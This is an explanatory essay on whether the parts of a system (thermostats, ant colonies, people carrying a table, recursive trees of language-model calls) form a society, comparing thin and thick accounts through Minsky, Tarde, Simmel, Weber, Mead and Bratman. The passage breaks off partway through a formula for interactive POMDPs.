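# When do the parts of a system form a society? Interfaces, recursive modelling and trees of language models

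## What is being disputed?

In everyday speech, a society is a group of people who live together under shared arrangements. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and biology also apply the word to insects, robots, software and the parts of a single mind, but they disagree about how widely it should apply. On the thin account, any hierarchy of components joined by interfaces is a society. On the thick account, components form a society only if each one models its own goals and those of the others. "Thin" and "thick" are shorthand for two families of views, and the writers on either side do not use these labels.

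*Societies of Autonomous Agents* (2024) gives a plain version of the thin account. It describes software agents stacked in levels, each with a list of the event types it takes from the level below and a list of the types it puts out. It calls this hierarchy a society with no further condition. *How Is an Agent Like a Wolf* requires more for artificial agents to have a social hierarchy. Each agent must have an internal representation of the other individuals and its relationships with them, be able to communicate how it perceives those relationships, and have some desire to reach its goals or rise in rank. This is close to the thick account, except that it does not mention representing what the others want.

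Writers seldom argue the two accounts against each other in one text. *Philosophical Ideas on the Simulation of Social Behaviour* (Gershenson, 2002), a paper for people who build computer simulations of societies, comes closest. Gershenson starts from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's strict idea that an action is social if an agent directs it at another with a purpose and treats the other as having purposes too. A robot that bumps into a second robot as if it were a movable obstacle has not acted socially, but one that bumps into it expecting a reaction has. If the second robot turns out to be a box, the action was still social, but it failed. A group whose members never interact socially is only a population. Gershenson also allows a permissive reading, in which the elements of any complex system behave socially, perhaps even carbon atoms that bind to one another. He does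 not choose between the two readings. He concludes that no definition of society will be satisfactory in every context, and warns that people who discuss social behaviour may be using the same words for different things.

### Components, interfaces, goals and models

A component is a part of a system that takes inputs from other parts and gives outputs to them. An interface is the fixed set of inputs and outputs through which one component interacts with another without access to its internal workings. A wall socket is an interface because a lamp plugged into it needs only the right voltage, however the power station produces it.

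The word "hierarchy" covers two kinds of arrangement in levels. One is delegation, in which agents on one level control those below. In *Hierarchies*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes an agent called Builder that moves nothing itself and only controls other agents, down to the ones that work the muscles. The other is composition, in which the parts on one level together make up the thing on the next, with nobody in charge. Minsky's *Heterarchies* gives a case of two agents where neither ranks above the other. To decide whether a scene contains three blocks or two, an agent called See may need Move to shift the front block, while Move needs See to check for obstacles, so each works for the other. His book treats such loops as part of the same society. The thin account therefore makes most sense if composition counts as hierarchy, because otherwise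 it would exclude ants and people carrying furniture.

A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, and towards which the system works again when something disturbs it. Having a goal in this sense requires no inner picture of the goal. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a proposal for finding agents in unlabelled data, shows how an observer could infer one. The observer records the system's internal states I and actions A over time, then looks for the reward function R (a rule that scores outcomes) that best accounts for the actions:

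R̂ = argmax_R P({A_t} | {I_t}, R) · P(R)

The first factor is the probability of the observed actions if the system were pursuing R, and P(R) is the weight the observer gives to R beforehand. The formula does not require R to exist as a separate state inside the system.

A model is a state inside a component that represents something and guides what the component does. An other-model represents another component's goals or beliefs, and a self-model represents the component's own. The thick account requires both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has neither, although it plays superbly. Antikythera's *Other Minds* describes the program as modelling the board, the possible paths through the game and how good each path is, but not its opponent's psychology or any self acting in the world.

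Predicting another component is also too little. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes to measure whether agent X represents agent Y by taking some memory m inside X and asking how much its past value reveals about Y's action, over and above X's present inputs, outputs and remaining internal states:

Δ = MI(m_{t−k}; A^Y_t | S^X_t, A^X_t, I^X_t without m)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. S^X, A^X and I^X are X's inputs, outputs and internal states, and k is a time lag. A heating control could score well on this measure. Suppose a pump keeps running for five minutes after each call for heat, and the thermostat stores the time of its last call. The stored time helps to predict what the pump is doing now, but it doesn't represent any goal of the pump's, so it isn't enough for the thick account.

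### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recast the old puzzle of whether a thermostat has any goals or beliefs as a question about prediction. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay summarising the central chapter of Dennett's book on the subject, sets out three ways to predict what a system will do.

The physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. It suits a rock sliding down a slope. From this stance, an old-fashioned thermostat is two bonded strips of metal that bend as the room cools until they close an electrical contact. In principle, physics would also predict people's behaviour, though nobody could do the calculation.

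Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. If they set a thermostat to 20 degrees, they expect the heating to come on below 20, whatever the mechanism inside. Such predictions fail when the device breaks or is in conditions it wasn't designed for. For example, knowing how a computer is supposed to work doesn't help predict what it will do when submerged in liquid helium.

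The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett's rule of thumb for beliefs is to attribute the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People routinely take this stance towards each other. It also works on a device as simple as a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. Dennett sees no definite point between such a device and a human being at which real belief begins. How far this makes agency relative to the observer is a separate dispute.

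The intentional stance belongs to whoever makes the prediction, so an engineer who takes it towards a boiler does not change the boiler. The thick account requires the components themselves to take something like this stance towards one another.

### Four cases

The simplest case is a central heating system with a thermostat, a boiler and a pump. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and, when the room is too cold, closes a switch that fires the boiler. The boiler then signals the pump to start, which pushes hot water round the radiators.

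An ant colony has far more parts and no controller. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, an essay on how different sciences describe agency, uses harvester ants as an example. Each ant follows chemical trails, drops chemicals when it is carrying food and avoids obstacles. Trails to good patches strengthen and others fade. If someone moves the food, the colony's traffic shifts there, and if someone blocks a path, the ants start using another.

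The third case is two people carrying a table through a house. One walks backwards and cannot see the step behind her. The other sees it, realises she does not know about it, slows down and says "step". She wants to turn left at the door and knows he cannot tell, so she lets him know. In the terms Gershenson borrows from Castelfranchi, slowing down is a weak social action because he takes her purpose into account when deciding what to do, while saying "step" is a strong one because he means to influence what she does.

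The last case involves a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A call is one request to such a program. One call receives a question, such as whether a town should build a tram line, and produces three narrower questions about cost, passengers and roadworks. Ordinary software sends each one to a new call, collects the answers and returns them to the first call, which writes the reply. Programmers already build versions with more levels. *Agentic Frameworks or Different Ways to Make LLM API Calls* describes calls that make further calls in a loop as an "ecosystem of recursive agents", though its author is unsure where anyone would need one.

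| Case | What crosses the interfaces | Thin account | Thick account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, boiler and pump | Electrical signals | Society | No society |
| Ant colony | Chemical trails | Society | No society |
| Two people carrying a table | Words, glances, pushes and pulls | Society | Society |
| A language-model call with three child calls | Text | Society | Open |

Whether the ants form a society depends on how their behaviour is described. If simple rules fully explain it, an ant responds to the trail without representing another ant's goals. Evidence that ants do represent each other's goals would change the answer.

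The language-model case is open for a different reason. In the plain arrangement, a child call receives its own question and nothing about the other two children. But a language model has learned from human writing about what people want, and it may represent the aims behind a question it receives. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that Google's model Gemini acts partly on a model of what the user or experimenter intends and what humans expect from it, since it avoids the bait when it reads a scenario as a trap. Even if that is right about users, a child call that represents its parent's aim still has no information about its siblings' aims unless somebody puts it in the prompt.

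Both accounts have awkward results, since the thin one counts the central heating as a society and the thick one excludes ants, which biologists routinely call social insects. Gershenson quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who defines a society as a group of individuals of one species, organised cooperatively, with reciprocal communication that goes beyond mating. The ants and the table carriers meet this definition, but the heating system and the language-model calls do not, because they belong to no species.

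### Agents, societies and collective agents

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the parts are agents, whether they form a society, and whether the whole is itself an agent.

Minsky's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *Examining the Society of Mind* explains that he uses "agent" for the simplest members of a mind, which are on the scale of a subroutine or a data structure. A system can therefore be a "society of agents" in his sense whether or not any of its parts has goals.

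Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, is concerned with the whole system. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, he calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as corporations and their departments. Computer networks, ecosystems and insect colonies come up as harder cases. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real "superagent" from agents that merely spend time together. His working test is whether it makes sense to take the intentional stance towards the collective. In the comments, one reader objects that the parts of a human mind are poorly described as agents. This is the closest the forum discussion comes to the dispute over societies, and nobody there argues about what would make the parts social.

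Whether a system's parts form a society is a separate question from whether the whole pursues a goal. Two chess players each model the other's goals and their own, so they form a society even on the thick account, but the pair pursues nothing together. An ant colony pursues food as a whole, although its ants do not form a society on that account. Scientific American quotes the biologist Michael Levin as saying that all intelligence is collective, because every cognitive system has parts. His claim is about how wholes become intelligent, and it would hold whether or not the parts were social.

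Another commenter replying to Kulveit separates agency in the members from agency in the pair, using a toy model the commenter calls "extremely simplistic". In this model, a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice available. Suppose two players each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin. Each toss can be uniquely best for the player who makes it, if she believes that the other's move depends on her own way of choosing. This happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The two tosses don't show intent as a joint choice, because together they make a lottery over four outcomes, and no preferences rank a lottery strictly above the best outcome in it. If both players pick a fixed option instead, the pair has collective intent as well.

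The dispute does not bear on whether anything in the system is conscious. The definitions concern inputs, outputs, internal states and behaviour, so someone could accept either account and hold any view about which systems have experiences.

The answer affects, first, how to explain what a system does. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats the attribution of memory or theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and to predict them from these) as a form of compression, which an observer chooses because it predicts well in a given context. By that standard, there is no reason to attribute models of others to the heating system, since the wiring diagram already covers everything it does. An account of the table carriers that left out such models would miss why he slowed down. He realised that she did not know about the step, and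 a list of the signals that pass between them does not contain that reason.

The number of agents changes too. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines an economist who sees the ant colony as thousands of actors responding to prices in the form of chemical trails, and a biologist who sees it as one superorganism with ants for cells. People can disagree in the same way about the language-model case. Someone who treats each call as an agent counts four, or five if the whole is an agent as well, while someone who sees a single program using itself as a tool counts one. If the advice about the tram line turns out badly, both can check the questions and answers that passed between the calls, but the person who counts four can also look into whether one of the calls was pursuing something different from the rest.

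## Is every hierarchy of interfaces a society?

### Five views and what they require

The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde gave the broadest answer. In *Monadology and Sociology*, Tarde (1895) noted that scientists already wrote about societies of animals and of cells, and he saw no reason to exclude atoms and stars. Many of his contemporaries compared societies to organisms, but he held that an organism is a society of cells, and he extended the idea to lifeless matter. He thought human societies grow more mechanical as they advance, with administration and industry replacing custom. He concluded that if a living body is a society, a mechanism must be one too, and that a molecule is something like an enormous nation that has stopped changing.

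A later chapter of Tarde's *Monadology and Sociology*, however, defines society as each individual's reciprocal possession of every other, where "possession" covers any hold one thing has on another. For example, when a railway first brings sea fish to an inland town, the townspeople gain fishermen and the fishermen gain customers. A farmer's possession of his cattle goes only one way, so Tarde calls it "extra-social". A strict chain of command would not meet this definition either, but Tarde doubts that any chain is so strict, because the elements under a ruler also exploit the ruler.

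Tarde also thought that everything has some form of mind. In his afterword to *Monadology and Sociology*, the translator Theo Lorenc explains that Tarde saw force as a basic kind of desire and the constancy of matter as a basic kind of belief. This makes Tarde an odd ally for the thin account, since he can call everything a society because he attributes something like belief and desire to everything. He also says that a person knows a rock as a whole and from the outside, and he contrasts this with the way people grasp one another. An interface lets one thing deal with another only from the outside, so for Tarde it falls short of the full social relation.

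The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead also counted stones and electrons as societies, in *Process and Reality* (1929), but for a reason unrelated to levels or interfaces. He thought the world consists of brief events. A group of events is a society if its members share a character and each inherits it from other members. A stone lasts because each moment of its history inherits its form from the one before. Events that don't inherit a shared character from one another are not a society, however close together they happen.

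Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is the usual source for societies of simple parts, but its glossary defines a society as an organisation of parts of a mind. Minsky reserved "community" for people because he did not want to suggest that a mind resembles a human community in any particular way. He did not always keep to this usage, and in *Hierarchies* he writes of designing "any society, be it human or mechanical". He did insist that the parts be mindless, arguing in *The Agents of the Mind* that explaining thought by parts that have thoughts of their own is circular. The thin account keeps his picture of how the parts work together and drops the restriction to minds.

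The biologist Michael Levin, who holds that all intelligence is collective, requires the parts of a system to be competent. In his view, cells, tissues and organs each solve problems at their own level. For example, newts with abnormally large cells still grow kidney tubules of normal width by using fewer cells. Levin doesn't sort things into agents and non-agents. He thinks experimenters should find out which way of treating a system lets them predict and control it most efficiently.

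The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants a theory of agency that applies at every scale, with cooperation central to it. He sees an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, which may each use different concepts. One may produce a clever plan that another can't criticise in the plan's own terms, but the other can still warn that plans of this sort tend to fail. Ngo thinks agents need this structure to cope in difficult domains where they have to form new concepts. His claim is about what makes something an agent, so it supports the thin account only if such a coalition is also a society.

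So none of the five writers holds exactly the thin account. Tarde and Whitehead use "society" as broadly as that account does, but for different reasons. Minsky, Levin and Ngo describe layered systems but require more than layers for a society.

### Building a tower of blocks

Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent called Play-with-Blocks turns on Builder.
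2. Builder turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, Add, which adds a block, and End, which decides whether the tower is high enough.
3. Add turns on Find, which locates a new block, Get, which picks it up, and Put, which places it on top.
4. Those agents rely on others such as See, Move, Grasp and Release, and further down, small agents work the muscles.
5. The steps repeat until End stops them.

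Most of what passes down this chain is a signal to start. But Find has to look for a block rather than a cup, and Builder can't send it a picture of a block because only See's memory holds information about how things look. In *Exploitation*, Minsky works through the same problem with an agent called Thirst, which needs a cup. Thirst activates one connection that makes See "hallucinate" a cup and another that turns on Find, which later turns on Get. Thirst doesn't send Find a description of a cup. If See becomes occupied with something else at the wrong moment, Get picks up the wrong object, which Minsky thinks often happens to infants.

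Each agent therefore works with very little information. Builder has no knowledge of what blocks look like, doesn't plan ahead and can't deal with accidents. Get can't interpret a request such as "get an apple and put it in the pail". Minsky explains in *Communication Among Agents* that it is too specialised to understand complicated wants and needs. *In-Sight* adds that the specialised parts of a brain almost certainly use different forms of representation, and that most pairs of agents can't communicate at all.

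Minsky calls the same thing an "agency" when it is seen from outside and an "agent" when it is seen from inside. Builder, for example, seems from outside to know how to build towers, but inside it is a few switches that turn one another on and off. Similarly, a driver treats the steering wheel as something that turns the car, until it breaks and she has to think about shafts and gears.

It is harder to see how agents can get by with so little information when Find has to avoid blocks that are already holding up the tower. Minsky remarks in *The World of Blocks* that Find would need to interpret what it sees in light of its own task to tell which blocks are free. *Easy Things Are Hard* states the common-sense rule that an object already serving an earlier goal should not be used for a new one. Find could follow this rule without a model of goals. If Put adds each block it uses to a list and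 Find skips any block on the list, neither needs to represent what the tower is for. The list would fail only in a case nobody had planned for, such as when someone else had put a block under the tower to steady it.

Builder also existed as a real program. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer at MIT. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs to make it work. When the vision programs performed badly, the team added programs that used touch sensors in the fingers to check where things were. The project showed that simple parts can build a tower, but it didn't show that a child's mind does it the same way.

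### Why stop anywhere?

The best argument for the thin account starts with groups that everyone agrees are societies. People deal with each other without knowing how the others work inside, and Minsky thinks the parts of a mind do the same. Someone who says "please pass the cup" relies on the listener's own memory instead of sending a picture of a cup, much as Thirst relies on See's memory. This ignorance is also useful, because a high-level part couldn't achieve anything complicated if it had to attend to every nerve and muscle.

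In Tarde's example of a great scientific theory, a scientist like Newton or Darwin depends on obscure workers who collected the facts. Anyone who acts in a society similarly relies on many people he has never heard of. A country of millions is a society, yet hardly any of its members model what any particular stranger wants. So if the thick account requires every member to model every other, it excludes the most obvious societies.

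Organs, cells and computer programs also have parts that use other parts through interfaces. According to this argument, any line between a nation and a molecule would be arbitrary, so the word "society" should apply at every level.

The point about strangers is good, and it means that a defender of the thick account must specify which others each member has to model. The rest of the argument is weaker. Not knowing how a person's hearing works is different from not knowing what they want. Someone who asks for the cup assumes that the listener can recognise a wish and may choose to grant it, whereas Thirst's signal to See works without any such assumption. The lack of a sharp line also proves little, because noon differs from midnight although no single minute divides day from night. One could also run the argument in the other direction, starting with two molecules, which plainly form no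 society, and adding parts until one had to conclude that no nation is a society either.

### Does the word still exclude anything?

One objection to the thin account is that it makes every machine a society, including central heating systems and washing machines, so we learn nothing about something by calling it a society.

Tarde would answer that a universal relation can still vary in kind and strength. Possession may be mutual or one-sided, and it may hold between single elements or between one element and an indistinct crowd. It may also be weak or strong, as the pull between two stars weakens with the square of the distance. These distinctions are real, but someone could make all of them without calling anything a society.

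Tarde also drew a claim about evolution from the comparison. New ideas enter a country with sailors and returning soldiers, and he held that new features likewise begin in an organism's outer cells and spread inwards. As evidence he cited the naturalist Carl Vogt, who believed that reptiles on the way to becoming birds grew feathers while their skeletons stayed the same. Later biology didn't support the general rule. Heritable variation begins with changes to the DNA of reproductive cells, wherever in the body its effects appear. The comparison was useful because it led to a claim that could be proved wrong, but it misled Tarde about evolution.

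The thin account excludes some systems. A heap of sand isn't a society, because its grains have no fixed inputs and outputs between them. But almost everything an engineer builds from more than a few parts still qualifies. Calling a system a society then means only that its parts work together without access to each other's insides, and engineers already call such systems modular.

### Where the division ends

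Another objection is that if every agent consists of cooperating agents, so does each of those agents, and the division never ends. A critic of Ngo's adds that without a stopping point the definition might fit any material, since materials consist of molecules and molecules consist of atoms. The critic's counterexample is a basic chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed rule. It pursues a goal well but has no smaller agents inside it.

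Ngo replies that the division stops at agents confined to very simple domains, such as recognising shapes or picking up a cup. The cup agent looks about one second ahead. Its goals could be a short list of scores: 1 if it picks up the cup, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. With so little to plan, planning hardly differs from following a rule of thumb.

Minsky needs the division to end for a different reason. He compares a theory of mind that has an intelligent part to the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed as having a person hidden inside. To avoid this defect, Minsky replaces any agent that does something complicated with a society of simpler ones, until only simple parts remain.

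Tarde divides things into parts without end. *Monadology and ethnography* (Marrero Guillamon, 2015) describes his basic elements as composite and of infinitesimal complexity. If they are composite, there is no smallest part that could explain the rest. Tarde doesn't want one, because he takes relations rather than isolated things as basic.

The thin account defined here avoids the objection. It requires a society to have components but doesn't require those components to be societies, so the hierarchy can end wherever there are no further interfaces. The difficulty arises only for definitions that make the parts the same kind of thing as the whole. But if the hierarchy ends at switches, the lowest society is a handful of switches, and we again face the complaint that the word "society" applies too easily.

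### Do the parts explain anything?

The reader who objected to Kulveit that the parts of a human mind are poor examples of agents also argued that researchers have known about this way of modelling a mind since Minsky, and that it appeals far more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists because it isn't very useful. Minsky admits in his glossary that nobody had yet simulated his book's theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers couldn't run enough agents.

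Ngo's critic has a similar doubt about the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small, specialised organisms that cannot survive alone. The critic argues that because the organisms work together so well, an observer can predict the colony as a single animal and ignore its members. On this view, strong pressure to perform well makes the parts of any agent work like gears in a machine.

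The critic also argues from machine learning, where the best game-playing systems are not bundles of smaller players. The critic adds that mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, don't seem worthwhile. That example now looks weak, because several large language models, including DeepSeek's V3, use the design. This does little to support Ngo, though, because the same training process shapes all the sub-networks towards one objective, so they divide the work but have no separate goals to negotiate over.

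Describing the parts is most useful when something goes wrong. If a thirsty child picks up a toy, her thirst alone doesn't explain the mistake, but the fact that Get depends on whatever See is occupied with does. So the complaint goes too far if it means that describing the parts is useless. But the same explanation would work for two programs sharing a camera, and calling them a society would add nothing to it. The word would explain more if the parts had goals that could conflict.

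### Conflict and bargaining

Minsky describes such a case in *Conflict*. The child also has an agent called Wrecker, which knocks things down. With nothing to smash, Wrecker activates Builder, but later the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. The simplest rule would let Wrecker decide, because it activated Builder. In Minsky's more realistic version, Play-with-Blocks activated both agents, and their conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks. A rival such as Play-with-Dolls may then take over. If the conflict continues, it also weakens the higher-level agent Play, and the child goes to eat or sleep.

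Neither agent needs a model of the other for this to happen. Conflict could therefore serve as a middle condition, stricter than the thin account and looser than the thick one, but it is a poor test on its own. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 would pass it, because they work against each other all day in the same room, while two people who agree about everything would fail. A better condition is that the parts have separate goals that could conflict, and some way of resolving conflicts when they occur.

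Bargaining is one such way. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the outcome x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the values they place on the outcome and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if they fail to agree. Suppose failure is worth 0 to both Builder and Wrecker, and their values are as follows.

| Outcome | Builder | Wrecker | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
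| Build a tower and leave it standing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smash it after a few blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Build a tall tower, then smash it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Toss a coin to choose who decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Bargaining leads to the tall tower. A single agent that added up the two values would pick it too, so this choice doesn't reveal that there are two parties. But if the tall tower is impossible, bargaining leads to the coin toss rather than either certain outcome. As the matching-pennies example showed, a single agent that maximises expected value would never strictly prefer the toss. Bargaining between parts can therefore show in the behaviour of the whole, which partly answers the doubt about whether the parts explain anything.

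Ngo's critic thinks such coalitions are unstable, because the members might choose a leader at random and then act as one agent. Ngo replies that choosing at random is very wasteful. In the table, it gives each party 0.5 when both could have had 0.8. He accepts that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but thinks that countries that do tend to fall behind those that don't. He also says that his theory needs much more mathematics, for example to show which coalitions would form under which conditions.

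Whether bargaining involves the thick account depends on who does the calculation. If Builder and Wrecker each work out what the other wants and would accept, they have other-models. But a separate component could collect both sets of values and do the multiplication, and then neither would need to represent the other. An auction can also work without other-models. Suppose the two submit sealed bids for control of the arm, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. Each one's best bid is what control is worth to it, whatever the other bids, so neither gains by predicting its rival.

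The middle condition therefore defines a distinct class. It includes the people carrying the table, since they have separate goals and can settle a disagreement by talking, but not the central heating, because the boiler and the pump have no goals that could conflict with the thermostat's. The test is still permissive. The heater and the air conditioner would pass it if someone added a controller that chose a temperature midway between their settings. But it excludes some layered machines, so anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that a hierarchy of interfaces is enough to form a society.

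## What must the components model on the stricter account?

Unlike the bargaining test, which concerns components' goals, the thick account concerns what components model. The thick account comes from several sociologists and philosophers, who agree that the members of a society must know something about one another but differ over what and how much.

### What members know about one another

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1910), in *How is Society Possible?*, started from Kant's claim that nature gets its unity from the mind that observes it. Colours, tones and resistances reach us unconnected, and the mind combines them into objects that obey laws. Similarly, chairs, a carpet and a mirror become "the furniture of a room" when someone thinks of them together. Simmel held that an outsider can group people in this way too, but a society doesn't need an outside observer because its members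 do the connecting themselves. Each member knows that he affects the others and is affected by them, and this knowledge unites them. It lies in the countless particular relationships in which one person takes himself to be connected with another, and doesn't require people to go about thinking "we are a society".

Simmel did not expect this knowledge to be accurate. A citizen who meets an army officer can't help seeing him as an officer, and colleagues see one another as colleagues. Nobody can fully grasp another person's individuality, so Simmel counted such typecasting among the conditions that make social life possible. His other two conditions are that everyone is also something besides a member, and that everyone assumes the whole contains a place that suits him. A later paper with the same title, *How Is Society Possible?*, argues that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient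 for a society to make sense as a coherent whole. One could accept this criticism of Simmel's list and still think that the members themselves create the unity.

Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, required less. He counted an action as social if its meaning to the person acting takes account of other people's behaviour. If two cyclists collide by accident, the collision is like a natural event, but if they swerve to avoid each other or trade insults afterwards, those actions are social. People who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain are usually not responding to one another. Weber's definition doesn't mention goals, so a cyclist who swerves because he expects the other to keep straight on has acted socially even if he has no idea where she wants to go.

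For Weber, a social relationship requires each party's actions to take account of the other's. The parties may be enemies, they may be badly wrong about each other, and one may act out of a friendship that the other does not feel. Weber also held that a relationship exists only as long as such actions remain likely. On his view, a state ceases to exist once nobody is likely to act with reference to it, whereas an interface can last for years without being used.

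The American philosopher George Herbert Mead connected knowledge of others with knowledge of oneself. The usual source for his view, *Mind Self and Society*, should be read with some care because it is a posthumous compilation of student notes and unpublished manuscripts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains. In it, Mead contrasts play with organised games. A child at play pretends to be a parent, then a teacher. In a baseball game, he has to keep in mind what all the other players are ready to do, at least where it affects his own next move. Mead called this organised set of attitudes the "generalized other". He thought people acquire a self by taking such attitudes towards themselves.

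Animals can adjust to one another without any of this. In what Mead called a conversation of gestures, the start of one animal's act prompts a response from another, and the start of that response makes the first animal adjust. A dog will fight any dog that tries to take its bone, but in Mead's view, a man who says "this is my property" calls up in himself the attitude to property that he expects everyone else to share.

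In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) makes a related argument about conversation. If A wants to stay consistent when talking to B, A needs a model of B that includes B's model of A, because B will notice if A departs from it. B's model of A may include A's model of B, and so on, "like a hall of mirrors". Drawing on the psychologist Michael Graziano, Agüera y Arcas suggests that people then model themselves in the same way, which they need to do because they have no more access to most of what happens in their own brains than to what happens in anyone else's. A simplified model of themselves lets them predict how they would feel about a choice before they make it.

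Mead and Agüera y Arcas may be right about how people come to have self-models, although Agüera y Arcas offers a plausible story without testing it. But an engineer could give a machine a self-model without giving it a model of anyone else. For example, a delivery robot could store the facts that it is trying to reach the depot and that it believes the bridge is open, and check this record before accepting a new order.

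### Acting together

The philosopher Michael Bratman describes something more demanding in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022). He takes up Margaret Gilbert's example of people who walk along a crowded pavement without colliding. Each person expects certain moves from the others and knows that the others' moves depend on what they expect from him. They are still not walking together, although Weber would already call their swerving social.

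Bratman's example of acting together is a trip to Boston. Two people share an intention to make the trip if all of these hold:

1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's own intention. This rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
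4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can find it out.

The travellers don't have to spell this out to themselves. Much of it may consist of dispositions, such as a readiness to help with the luggage. They may also have different reasons for going, and they need not owe each other anything.

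Bratman claims only that these elements are enough for acting together and allows that other mechanisms could be enough too. He also sets aside the complications of larger groups. An earlier draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008), confines the topic to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest. It includes people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor. Applying Bratman's conditions to a hierarchy in which some components command others therefore requires extending them. The conditions are also a poor definition of a society, because the people of a country can live under shared arrangements without all intending to do any one thing together.

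### Four conditions

These writers' different requirements fall under four conditions. A component might need a model of the other components, a model of itself, a model of how the others model it, or common knowledge with them.

Dennett's orders of intentionality help compare them. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world but none about beliefs or desires. A thermostat that "wants" the room warmer is at most first-order. A second-order system has beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires, its own or someone else's. Each further layer adds one to the order. The two people carrying the table can illustrate all four conditions.

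| Condition | What it looks like with the table | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model | He believes that she wants to turn left | Second |
| Self-model | He believes that he himself wants to stop for a rest | Second |
| Recursive modelling | He believes that she believes he wants to stop | Third |
| Common knowledge | Both know what each wants, both know that both know, and so on | No finite order |

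An other-model and a self-model are of the same order, and neither implies the other. The delivery robot has only a self-model. A guard dog might have only an other-model, if it represents what a burglar wants but acts on its own desires without representing them. Recursive modelling is stronger than an other-model, because an agent that represents what another agent believes about it thereby represents one of the other agent's beliefs.

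Common knowledge has an exact definition. Let E(p) mean that everyone in the group knows p. Then p is common knowledge if

C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))), and so on without end.

On the thick account, p would have to be a statement about the members' goals. Two people carrying a table might have common knowledge that there is a step behind one of them, yet neither might know where the other wants to put the table. Bratman's requirement that intentions be out in the open is weaker than the full definition of common knowledge, since he asks only that each person be able to find out what the other intends.

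The phrase "models the goals of the others and its own" requires an other-model and a self-model, both of second order, but not recursive modelling or common knowledge. Suppose two neighbours spy on each other. Each knows his own aims, works out what the other wants and plans around it, but neither suspects that he is being watched. Taken literally, the thick account makes them a society of two. Weber's definition of a social relationship also seems to cover them, since each takes account of the other's behaviour. Simmel would disagree, because neither man knows that he affects the other. Mead would also want each to take the other's attitude towards himself.

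A defender of the thick account can accept the neighbours as an odd but harmless case, or exclude them by requiring third-order models. In practice, representing someone's goals often takes a third-order model anyway, because many goals are about other people's beliefs. When she wants him to know that she is turning left, he can't represent her goal without representing something about how she sees him.

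### Which others?

"The others" could mean every other member or only a component's neighbours, the members with which it exchanges inputs and outputs. The choice makes a large difference even in small systems. A language-model call with three child calls would need 4 × 3 = 12 other-models if each member had to model every other, but only six if each modelled just its neighbours, because the children exchange nothing with one another. The wider reading also faces the earlier problem of strangers, since a town of 10,000 people would need almost 100 million other-models.

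The narrower reading counts a town as a society but has trouble separating one society from another. A baker models the miller who supplies his flour, the miller models a farmer, and the farmer models a tractor dealer abroad. If a chain of neighbours is enough to make one society, the baker and the dealer belong to the same one. Some people would accept this, but it conflicts with the ordinary idea that two countries can trade with each other and still be separate societies.

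Mead's generalized other suggests a solution, because it lets a member model most of the others as a group. Mead thought that complex institutions are possible only if everyone involved can take the general attitudes of all the others towards those institutions, but he did not require a separate model of each person. Similarly, in Weber's example of money, someone accepts a banknote because he expects many people he has never met to accept it from him later. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* makes a related distinction between joint agency among partners and the collective agency of a whole cultural group, which rests on the group's common ground.

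On the most sensible reading, then, a component must individually model the components whose particular choices it has to respond to, and may use one general model for all the others. The general model must still include goals, such as strangers' wish for money to spend, and not just predict that they will take a banknote.

### Where the regress stops

Models of models can go on indefinitely, so anyone who wants to build a component that uses them has to decide where to stop. One formal method is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes decisions by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises the probabilities after each observation and picks the action with the best expected result. The interactive version treats another agent's mind as one more thing to be uncertain about:

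IS_{i,0} = S

IS_{i,l} = S × M_{j,l−1}, for l = 1, 2, 3 and so on

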